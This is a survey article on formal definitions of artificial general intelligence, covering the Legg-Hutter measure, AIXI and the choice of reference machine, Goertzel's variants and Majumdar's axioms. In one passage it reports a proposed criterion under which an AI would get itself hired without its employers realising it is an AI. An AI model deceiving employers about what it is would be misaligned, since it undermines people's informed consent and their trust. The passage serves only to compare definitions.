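# Formal definitions of artificial general intelligence and their critiques

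## What a formal definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do, rather than one job such as playing chess or sorting mail. Researchers agree on little beyond that. Since about 2000, several have tried to define AGI mathematically, by averaging a system's performance over an enormous collection of tasks, by measuring how well it learns when time and data are short, or by looking at its capacity to improve itself. Anyone writing a mathematical definition has to settle points that ordinary wording can leave vague, and the informal definitions are a good guide to which points those are.

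Under the most familiar definition, an AGI can do any intellectual task a human can. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the company's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare the Charter's definition with Microsoft's (matching human performance at all tasks) and Google's (being at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks). Different machines would meet these definitions. A program that could do every desk job but no physical work would meet Google's, and whether it met the Charter's would depend on how much of the world's economically valuable work is done at desks.

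A definition that compares machines with humans must also specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. An average adult cannot translate Finnish into Korean, so even a very bad translation program outperforms the average adult, but it does worse than any professional translator.

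"Most economically valuable work" also needs a unit of measurement, since counting tasks, hours or wages would each give a different "most." Which work is valuable also changes as prices change. People were once paid to do arithmetic by hand, but machines now do it for almost nothing, so a measure based on what people are paid for today gives a system no credit for it. The Charter also does not specify an acceptable error rate. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if its errors are independent, which some employers could accept and others could not. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole Internet or use vast computing power to answer the simplest query. Bach treats resource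 use as part of the definition, whereas OpenAI's wording sets no limit on it.

Precision alone does not solve this problem. Fletcher and Khan also describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. An accountant could more or less check that criterion, but a very narrow product with a very large market would meet it.

The wording of a definition has a large effect on forecasts of AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as a family of related concepts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap may reflect an expectation that firms will adopt new machines slowly, but rewording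 a question while keeping its definition can also move the answers by ten to fifteen years. According to Fortune (2026), some computer scientists avoid the term altogether because they think it is undefined and unmeasurable. Fried (2026) reported in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said he believes the company has reached AGI.

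### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future wars. Gubrud used it to mean machines that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He did not require the systems to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

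The phrase caught on only after other people reinvented it. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, Voss and Jovanović (2023) credit Goertzel, Legg and Voss with jointly coining the term.

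Voss and Jovanović say the term AGI was meant to mark a return to the original aim of AI in the 1950s, after decades in which the field had turned to solving one problem at a time. They objected that the intelligence in that work belonged to the programmer, who understood the problem and wrote a solution for the machine to run. A general system would keep acquiring knowledge and skills by itself. Goertzel (2007) likewise described an AGI as a system that can reflect on itself and "creatively learn and adapt". He liked that the term echoed the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But he also granted that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, so generality has to come in degrees.

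The term AGI has carried two ideas almost from the start. Gubrud defined it by the work a machine can take over, while the 2002 group defined it by a machine's ability to learn work nobody prepared it for. The company definitions are closer to Gubrud's, and the complaint that a definition "misses adaptation" usually comes from people who hold the 2002 group's idea. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now use AGI to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. Musser responds by treating generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

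### The mathematical vocabulary

Many of the formal proposals borrow their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate it with a game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, in this case the apparatus that tosses the coins and pays out. It returns observations (here, how the coins landed) and a numerical *reward* ($1 or nothing). The *agent* is a rule that maps everything observed and done so far to the next action, such as "always guess one head" or "guess whichever total has come up most often". Many authors call that rule a *policy* and use "agent" for the machine that follows it, but Legg and Hutter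 treat the two as the same.

With fair coins, the first rule is the best possible and earns 50 cents a round on average. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and exactly one head in 32 percent. The counting agent loses some rounds while it learns this, but then earns twice as much per round on average as the agent that always follows the first rule.

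Comparing the agents overall requires a *task distribution*, which assigns each task a probability that determines how much it counts in the average. If the fair and the biased coins each get one half, the stubborn agent averages 41 cents a round and the counting agent, in the long run, 57. If the fair coins get 99 percent, the long-run gap shrinks to about a third of a cent, even though neither agent has changed. A few early mistakes in a short game can then erase the gap. An author cannot always avoid choosing a distribution by weighting all tasks equally. With infinitely many tasks, as in Legg and Hutter's definition, equal probabilities cannot add up to one, so some tasks must count for more than others.

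A *resource budget* is a cap on the time, memory, data or energy that an agent may use. Without one, a program can play perfect chess by searching every possible game, which it cannot do in three minutes on a phone.

Other proposals lean on the theory of computation. A *universal Turing machine* is an idealised computer that can run any program whatever; a laptop that never ran out of storage would be one. Given such a machine *U*, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print it:

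K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since "print 0 a trillion times" is a short program. A record of a trillion fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. A string's complexity depends on the machine's programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator between the two.

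A function is *computable* if some program returns its value for every input after finitely many steps. The odds in the coin game are computable, even though no program can predict how fair coins will land. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single program answers it correctly in every case. The standard example is whether a given program will ever stop running. If a checker could always answer this correctly, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite, looping forever if the checker outputs "stops" and stopping if it outputs "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable for a related reason. If a program of ten thousand bits could compute it, a slightly longer program could search for the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits and print it.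 That program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. However, the length of any program that prints a string is an upper limit on the string's complexity.

A *fixed point* of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. If you enter 1 on a calculator set to radians and keep pressing the cosine key, the display shows 0.540, 0.858, 0.654, 0.793, and eventually settles at 0.739, which solves the equation x = cos x. Any other starting number gives the same result, because after two presses the display is between 0.54 and 1, and within that range each further press reduces the distance to the fixed point by at least 15 percent. By contrast, adding one has no fixed point. Squaring has two, 0 and 1, but repeatedly squaring 1.1 produces ever larger numbers without limit. If a function takes in a program and returns a supposedly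 better one, whoever proposes it therefore has to show that a fixed point exists and, separately, that repeated improvement converges to it.

### Scales, thresholds and mechanisms

Knowing what kind of definition an author intended helps readers avoid faulting it for failing at something it was never meant to do. Some definitions give a scale, which assigns every system a number or a rank without setting a threshold. IQ is a relative scale, with the average for a reference group set at 100. Legg and Hutter think a relative scale is unsuitable for machines, because their abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and their average would shift with every new product, so they look for an absolute measure.

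OpenAI's Charter sets a threshold, which a system meets if it outperforms humans at most valuable work. Choosing a cut-off turns a scale into a threshold, but that choice needs a justification separate from the scale. Even people who use the term AGI daily show signs of unease about thresholds. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as no longer thinking of AGI as "a moment in time", and describes a 2023 Google DeepMind proposal that grades systems on six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman".

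Other definitions specify a mechanism, or at least a way of working. Voss and Jovanović list capacities an AGI must have, including learning incrementally in real time, forming new concepts by itself and unlearning what no longer holds. Legg and Hutter deliberately avoid any such list because they treat intelligence as the effect of capacities like these, and a machine might get the same effect from capacities that humans lack. Both approaches can admit awkward cases. A system that never stops learning but is bad at everything could meet a purely mechanistic definition. A definition based on performance on a test could admit a giant table that stores a good answer for every situation in the test, though most people would hesitate to call a table intelligent.

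Much of that hesitation comes from the difference between what a system can do now and what it can learn to do. Legg and Hutter illustrate this by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Opinions divide because the child learns faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. Most IQ tests are "static", meaning they check what someone knows or can solve on the spot. A "dynamic" test gives a series of problems with feedback after each and measures improvement, but it takes more of the tester's time and leaves more room for the tester's bias.

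The disagreement is partly about how long one is willing to wait. In an example from the same paper, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. A second spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are about 90 and 36. The second agent draws level at around cycle 640 and stays ahead from then on. Legg and Hutter think that solving a hard problem at once mostly takes experience, and that solving it eventually may only take trying everything. They therefore see intelligence as the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. That seems sensible, but a formal definition has to specify what "as quickly as the problem allows" means.

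### Five questions for any proposal

Five questions bring out where the formal proposals differ.

1. What does the definition quantify over? It might be every environment a computer could simulate, a chosen list of tasks, the jobs in an economy, or successive versions of one program. *Generality* means competence across many different tasks, as opposed to a high score on a few, so the choice of set decides how much the word is worth.

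2. Who chooses the weights or the evaluator? The *evaluator* is the test or utility function that decides whether a modified system counts as better. Sometimes the choice is in plain view. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and, as Fletcher and Khan report, would apply it once AI could get itself hired, without its employers realising what it was, for half of all "money-weighted" jobs. There the labour market sets the weights. Weighting every possible problem equally is no way out even where the problems are finite in number, because by the no-free-lunch theorem all methods then tie, roughly speaking.

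3. Does it count resources? If it does not, exhaustive search can qualify as intelligence. If it does, someone has to say how many seconds of computing are worth one more correct answer.

4. Can anyone compute it or test it? An incomputable measure can still rank agents in principle, and proofs about it can be informative. It will not settle an argument between two companies about whose system is more general.

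5. Does it still apply if the world or the system changes? Legg and Hutter remark that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would have remained a formidable player under altered rules, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people reworked it. A rating earned under the old rules would not have revealed that difference. Change in the system itself is harder to pin down. If an agent is a rule covering every possible history, then learning from experience does not alter the agent at all, since the rule already contains whatever it will do after a month of practice. A developer who retrains the system, or a system that rewrites its own code in a way the original rule did not cover, produces a new agent, and the old score belongs to the old one.

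## Legg and Hutter: average reward across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Veness (2011) report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this definition distils some 70 informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter translate it into mathematics term by term, and nearly every later objection concerns one of those translations.

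### From a sentence to a formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sends the agent a reward between 0 and 1 in every cycle, and every agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Building a goal into the agent would limit it to that goal, and explaining goals in words would rule out any agent without language, such as a dog. An animal trainer uses treats in the same way. The dog always wants treats, but the trainer decides whether it gets them for sitting, fetching or opening a latch.

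Legg and Hutter interpret "ability to achieve" as the total reward an agent can expect, which again raises the question of how long to wait for rewards. The standard answer in reinforcement learning is to discount later rewards, multiplying the reward in cycle *i* by γ^i for a γ slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles away is worth about 0.42 now, and an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. That is enough for noughts and crosses, but for any horizon, some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition rather than one for each γ, so they admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, however long the interaction lasts. The expected total for agent π in environment μ, written V(π, μ), then always lies between 0 and 1.

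Each environment now sets the timing of its rewards. If an environment gives 1/2 for the right action in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, an agent that needs three cycles to work out what to do loses seven-eighths of the total reward. If an environment gives no reward before cycle 1,000, an agent loses nothing by exploring slowly until then.

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment whose probabilities a program can compute. Without this restriction, the range would include environments that no computer could run, most of which have no pattern to learn. Computable environments can still be random, as the coin game is. Legg and Hutter know of no evidence that a computer could not simulate the physical universe in this sense, so they doubt that the restriction excludes anything real.

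Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, so the last step is to choose weights. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that among hypotheses that fit the data one should prefer the simplest. Intelligence tests already rely on it. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. To reward agents, on average, for reasoning in this way, they give an environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight. Put together:

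Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all the admissible environments, and Υ(π) is the *Legg-Hutter score* of agent π.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A complex environment with thousands of interacting parts is still easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Go is hard to play well, even though its rules fit on a page.

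Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks some familiar agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets nearly all the available reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and acts randomly one time in ten, scores higher because it picks up some pattern in most environments. It fails where reward depends on doing something different from last time, since its table doesn't record its own last action. An agent with a longer table that includes this action can handle those environments. Planning two steps ahead also helps, for instance in a playground game that gives a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, none for climbing it and a much larger one for sliding down.

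### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. Hutter had defined AIXI before the measure existed, and the measure comes from his equations for it. AIXI treats each computable environment μ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with a starting probability of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight. To choose an action, it considers every way the interaction could continue, weights each continuation by the current probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

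AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that trying something unfamiliar is worthwhile whenever the information is likely to bring more reward later, and that AIXI stops once it expects no such gain. They add that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. No agent could, because one environment can reward exactly the action that another penalises. AIXI gets the highest average reward when environments are weighted by its own starting beliefs.

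Legg and Hutter use an example to show why they score expected success. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks a player "yes or no?" about each. By the thirteenth note, "yes" has won every time, so it is the intelligent answer, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who gives it this time. A player who missed the pattern might answer "no" and survive.

### How much the simplest environments count

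Suppose there are only three environments. The first rewards pressing the same button repeatedly and has complexity 2. The second rewards alternating between two buttons and has complexity 5. The third is a small maze with complexity 10. (Real programs for these tasks would be longer.) One agent can only press the same button. The other can alternate buttons and run the maze, but never learns to keep pressing the same button.

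| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Button-presser earns | Maze-runner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternating buttons | 5 | 0.031 | 0 | 1 |
| Maze | 10 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.25** | **0.032** |

The button-presser wins by nearly eight to one. It would still win with only 13 percent of the reward available for its one task. If AIXI's first move committed it permanently to one of the three tasks, it would press the button too.

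Alexander (2019) turns this into a general objection in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those at or below 100. On this view, a tiny and unrepresentative set of environments determines the result, even though the measure nominally covers every computable environment.

The three-environment example exaggerates the problem by including only one environment at each level of complexity. Longer programs carry less weight each, but there can be many more of them. The maze-runner would tie if it could solve 224 environments of complexity 10 along with the alternating buttons. Still, the weights of all environments add up to at most 1. Alexander is therefore right that for any amount, however small, there is a level of complexity beyond which the infinitely many remaining environments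 together contribute less than that amount. The same is true of any task distribution over infinitely many environments, though, and the figure of 100 is not special, since the level depends on the programming language used to measure complexity.

Alexander's alternative avoids averaging. He counts each environment as a vote for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of the margin. To turn infinitely many votes into a result, he uses a *free ultrafilter*, which specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win and never includes a finite set. Performance in the simplest million environments therefore cannot decide the result by itself. The method has serious drawbacks. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can exhibit one, and two different ultrafilters can rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

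### The choice of reference machine

The universal computer that defines K is called the *reference machine*, and it is in effect a programming language. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine mattered little, because an environment's complexity in two languages differs by at most the length of a translator between them, which should be short for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on its complexity, so a translator of only ten bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. In a language with a very short command for mazes and a long one for pressing a button repeatedly, the maze might have complexity 2 and the button 10. The maze-runner would then win by 0.28 to 0.001. *AI Evaluation* (2014) attributes this dependence on the machine to the previous problem, the heavy weight given to very small environments.

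Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the dependence can get. Their main construction, the *dogmatic prior*, starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". They then design a reference machine that puts almost all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent acts. An AIXI built on this machine assigns a high probability to disaster if it acts. It never learns otherwise, because the dangerous environment looks exactly like a harmless one until the agent acts. As long as AIXI expects more than some small reward ε from doing nothing, it keeps doing nothing. In a task that rewards predicting the next binary digit, the same method can hold AIXI to a rule that gets one digit in three right, when tossing a coin would get half.

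The choice of reference machine can therefore move a score almost from one end of the scale to the other. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score within ε of the maximum, however small ε is. They also show that AIXI, built on an ordinary machine, can score below ε on a measure that uses another machine, even though the best agents there score above 1 − ε. This takes only one heavily weighted environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If that environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001. No agent can score exactly 0 or exactly 1, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any.

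Requiring short translators does not help much. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, a dogmatic machine with ε at one in a thousand can imitate the ordinary machine with ten extra bits. A translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the favoured rule and ε, but it is also short if the rule is "do nothing". They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They trace AIXI's failures to too little exploration, which leaves its initial bias in place. Adding an exploration rule can help the agent, but it does not fix the measure, which someone can still rig by choosing the machine.

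Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that the dependence on the choice of machine might be a feature, since there are many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. This position is coherent, but it gives up the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter set out to find.

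Alexander and Hutter also propose a condition that would narrow the choice of reference machine. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish, and pair every environment with a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. A reference machine is *symmetric* if each environment has the same complexity as its mirror image. One can make such a machine from any other by starting every program with a keyword, POS or NEG, that sets the sign of the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards behaves identically in both members of a pair, so if its expected reward is 0.6 in one, it is −0.6 in the other, and its total score is zero. An agent that is good at collecting punishment gets a negative score. Leike and Hutter, whose rewards run from 0 to 1, mention a symmetric prior that would give an agent acting at random a score of one half.

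*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as a candidate for an inherently desirable property of a reference machine, while granting that such properties are elusive. Symmetry prevents the most embarrassing result, since "do nothing" ignores rewards and must now score zero. But it does not single out one machine, because the construction works on any machine. A language biased towards chess, for example, has a symmetric version that is just as biased towards chess.

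### The case against Occam weighting

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Dominitz and Manski welcome the idea of judging an agent by its decisions across many environments, but object to the principle behind the weights. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be true. They argue that science finds simplicity alongside complexity, with particles forming planets and people forming nations. They also cite work in statistical learning theory that defends a preference for simple hypotheses as a way to learn well, without assuming that the truth is simple.

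This reflects a different view of good decisions. In decision theory, a person chooses an action without knowing which of several possible states the world is in. Almost everyone agrees on discarding an action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The best of the remaining actions usually differs from state to state, and the theory doesn't determine which to take. One can choose by averaging over the states, but the result depends on the weights. AIXI is optimal for one particular set of weights, and Dominitz and Manski see no credible basis for them.

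They also complain that "simplicity" is vague. This is less convincing, because Kolmogorov complexity defines the word exactly once someone picks a reference machine, although Leike and Hutter's results show how much depends on that choice. The complaint about truth is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter support Occam's razor mainly by saying that people generally consider it rational. They do need weights that shrink, and description length is a natural basis for them, but this gives no reason to read the weights as the chances of meeting each environment in real life.

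### From a definition to a test

Nobody can compute a Legg-Hutter score exactly, because that would require computing K for every environment. AIXI can't be computed for the same reason, and its planning would be impractically slow even if K were known. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not also be a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Under the standard definition, a random sequence has no regularity of any kind, but statisticians can only check for a list of regularities. If passing those checks were the definition, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed them.

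Legg and Veness built a test that approximates the score. It generates programs at random, runs an agent in the environment each one describes, and averages the rewards. A given *n*-bit program appears with probability 2^(−n), so short programs appear more often and the test doesn't need to calculate complexity. For the reference machine, they used BF, a language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that writes a random value. They stopped any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, a limit that about 90 percent of programs stayed within, and discarded programs that lacked an instruction to read the agent's actions or to write output. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent acting at random scores zero.

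They tried the test on six agents, using 10,000 programs for all but the slowest. In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the expected order. From worst to best, they were a random agent, a program that only tracks the average reward of each action, three increasingly sophisticated learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its elaborate model of the world takes longer to learn, but the order of the other agents stayed the same.

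Legg and Veness consider the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. They altered theirs in several ways, changing the number of symbols on the tape and swapping the positions of observation and reward, and the results held up. But these were all variants of one language, so the results are weak evidence about languages in general.

Their sample also helps in judging Alexander's objection. Almost 40 percent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Each symbol carries a little over three bits, so a complexity of 100 corresponds to roughly 30 symbols, and Legg and Veness found many environments of that length incomprehensible. In this language, at least, many environments that are "simple" in Alexander's sense would baffle a person. Legg and Veness discarded programs without input or output, which somewhat exaggerates this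 result because it removes the most trivial environments.

### Goertzel's variants: chosen tasks and a charge for resources

A person who is hopeless at most computable environments may be very good at the ones that people meet. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted a measure that suits humans and practical AI systems, which combine some universality with specialisation. He therefore lets the user choose the weights. *Pragmatic general intelligence* is an agent's expected success when one distribution, ν, supplies the environments and another, γ, supplies the goals:

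Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g)

Here *g* is a goal, and V is how well agent π achieves it in environment μ. Because goals are separate from environments, one maze can serve for several tasks, such as escaping quickly or drawing a map. If a warehouse company gives the maze in the earlier example a weight of 0.9 and the single button 0.05, the maze-runner easily outscores the button-presser.

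*Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* also accounts for computing resources, by dividing an agent's success by the amount it uses. An agent that achieves 0.9 with three units of computing scores 0.3, less than one that achieves 0.4 with a single unit. This addresses the complaint that exhaustive search can pass for intelligence under the Legg-Hutter score, which ignores resource use. But division is a crude way to weigh success against resources, because a nearly useless device can get the highest score if it uses very little computing. An agent that achieves 0.01 with a thousandth of a unit scores 10, more than either of the other two.

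Goertzel adds a separate measure of an agent's "degree of generality" to distinguish general from narrow AI. He needs it because users choose the weights, so a high score no longer implies breadth. If all the weight is on chess, for example, Deep Blue counts as highly intelligent. The variants thus still depend on a choice, but it is now an explicit choice of distributions rather than a hidden choice of reference machine, which makes it easier to debate. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), a later restatement, treats rewards as capturing only the goal-achieving side of intelligence and says a broader account would also cover systems that organise themselves and form patterns in themselves and their surroundings.

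### An agent outside its own world

All these versions treat the agent and the environment as two separate functions that exchange messages. An action can affect what the environment sends next but not the agent's function, and the formula does not refer to the program, memory or hardware that produces the agent's actions.

A robot that drops a hammer on its own computer stops working. In the model, however, the environment still sends another observation and the agent's function still returns another action. If the robot overwrites part of its own code in a way that the original function did not cover, the model cannot represent the change. Leike and Hutter use a version in which the environment may stop producing observations, which they note can be interpreted as the agent's death, but this version still doesn't represent changes to the agent's program. A theory of self-improvement, such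 as Goertzel's later account of AGI as a fixed point of recursive improvement, therefore has to include the program in the mathematics.

AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself incomputable, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world, or another AIXI that it might meet. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues addressed both problems in 2025 with an extended theory, in which an agent reasons about environments that may contain other universal agents.

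The set-up also counts only what an agent learns within a single environment, because the agent starts each environment in the sum with nothing carried over from the others. Alexander contrasts this with chess ratings, which allow for players who improve from game to game. He concludes that his own comparisons, which use the same kind of agent, do not suit humans.

### How Google DeepMind uses the measure

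Legg and Hutter co-authored *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which uses their score to give some formal grounding to a discussion of artificial superintelligence (ASI). Genewein and colleagues say they do not mean the score literally. They take from it the idea that intelligence forms a continuum, so one can discuss AGI and ASI without fixing the exact score at which either begins.

They place three markers along this continuum. An AGI performs at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, although they expect the first one to be superhuman at many of them, as current models already are. An ASI outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. They imagine it competing against tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because the experts could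 otherwise, in principle, build an ASI to solve the problem for them. The end point is "universal AI", meaning AIXI, which real systems can approach but never reach.

The first two markers rest on comparisons with people, and nobody knows where people fall on the Legg-Hutter scale. Legg and Hutter wondered whether the human score might be unimpressive compared with those of some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. Legg and Veness mention experiments with small, randomly generated environments in which people did no better than a simple table-based learner, perhaps because random patterns suit algorithms. If the full measure gave a similar result, a machine could pass the human score without being able to do any human job. Genewein and colleagues allow for a narrower set of tasks, such as those of present or future human interest. They prefer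 to give these tasks more weight rather than exclude the others, because exclusion would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

They also caution against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with only its prior, so its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training algorithm, and the proper measure is average reward over a whole lifetime, including early mistakes. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has already processed the same training data. A specialised system might still win on a particular set of benchmarks, but Genewein and colleagues say that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set broadens.

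This is a good reply to the charge that the definition misses continuous adaptation, if adaptation means learning from experience. Many computable environments keep changing, and an agent that stops learning will lose reward in them. The reply works less well for the way companies improve their systems. Engineers choose new data, fix faults and train again, and a lifetime score for "the architecture and its training" has to treat all those decisions as part of one fixed rule. Such a score would also belong to the training procedure, whereas people who ask whether a company has built AGI usually have a particular model in mind. That model has its own Legg-Hutter score, since the formula applies to any agent, but a frozen model's score does not measure what its developers could turn it into next.

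## Majumdar's axioms, and the argument that nothing is general

The Legg-Hutter score folds learning into one lifetime average, using weights that the reference machine fixes in advance. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, leaves the weights open and makes learning a requirement of its own. The result is a *predicate*, a statement that is either true or false of a given agent:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

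Here A is the agent, T is a family of tasks and μ is a distribution over those tasks. (In Legg and Hutter's formula, μ stood for a single environment.) Π is a performance measure that scores the agent on each task from 0 to 1, and B is a resource budget that here also caps the use of outside tools. Majumdar argues that "A is AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the other four, much as "the station is on the left" is neither until someone specifies which way to face.

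### Nine axioms

To count as an AGI, an agent has to satisfy nine axioms. The first is *breadth*:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is a random task from μ

To have breadth, the agent must reach the pass mark θ on all but a fraction δ of its tasks, counted by weight. Suppose 69 percent of an office assistant program's tasks are letters, 30 percent are spreadsheets and 1 percent are handwritten forms. It scores 0.9 on letters, 0.85 on spreadsheets and 0.3 on forms, and the pass mark is 0.8. The program fails only on forms, which are 1 percent of its tasks, so it has breadth if δ is 5 percent.

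Majumdar lists four other core axioms. *Adaptivity* requires the agent to reach a pass mark on most tasks after limited practice within the task. *Transfer* requires experience with earlier tasks from μ to raise the agent's average on new ones by at least a fixed amount. *Compositionality* requires that an agent able to do two tasks separately can usually do them in combination, on a budget that grows only moderately. *Robustness* requires performance to stay within a margin on most tasks when someone rephrases the task or adds noise to the input.

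Four more axioms cover autonomy (pursuing high-level goals without reprogramming), tool use (tools must raise the average score), calibration (an agent that reports 80 percent confidence should succeed about 80 percent of the time) and constraint adherence (the agent must rarely break safety or other rules, and must be competent while obeying them).

The transfer axiom excludes the giant table of stored answers, which gains nothing from experience. But the axioms do not require an agent to keep learning. A frozen model that already passes most tasks satisfies adaptivity without changing. It can satisfy transfer too, because that axiom compares a trained agent with an untrained copy, and all the training can happen before release. A frozen model also satisfies the weaker form of adaptivity in Majumdar's appendix, which requires that practice not lower expected performance.

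The transfer axiom also excludes agents that already score near the maximum. If the required gain is 0.1, an agent that averages 0.95 with no prior experience cannot satisfy the axiom, because scores cannot exceed 1. The tool-use axiom excludes high-scoring agents in the same way. Exempting agents near the maximum would fix both axioms.

A more serious gap is that no axiom requires μ to cover varied tasks. Majumdar describes the task family as heterogeneous, but the formulas still work if all the weight is on chess. Goertzel, who also lets users choose the weights, dealt with this by adding a separate measure of generality.

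### The no-free-lunch theorem

Majumdar rejects defining AGI as the ability to learn anything, because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. If every possible problem counts equally, every learning method is on average no better or worse than guessing at predicting unseen cases.

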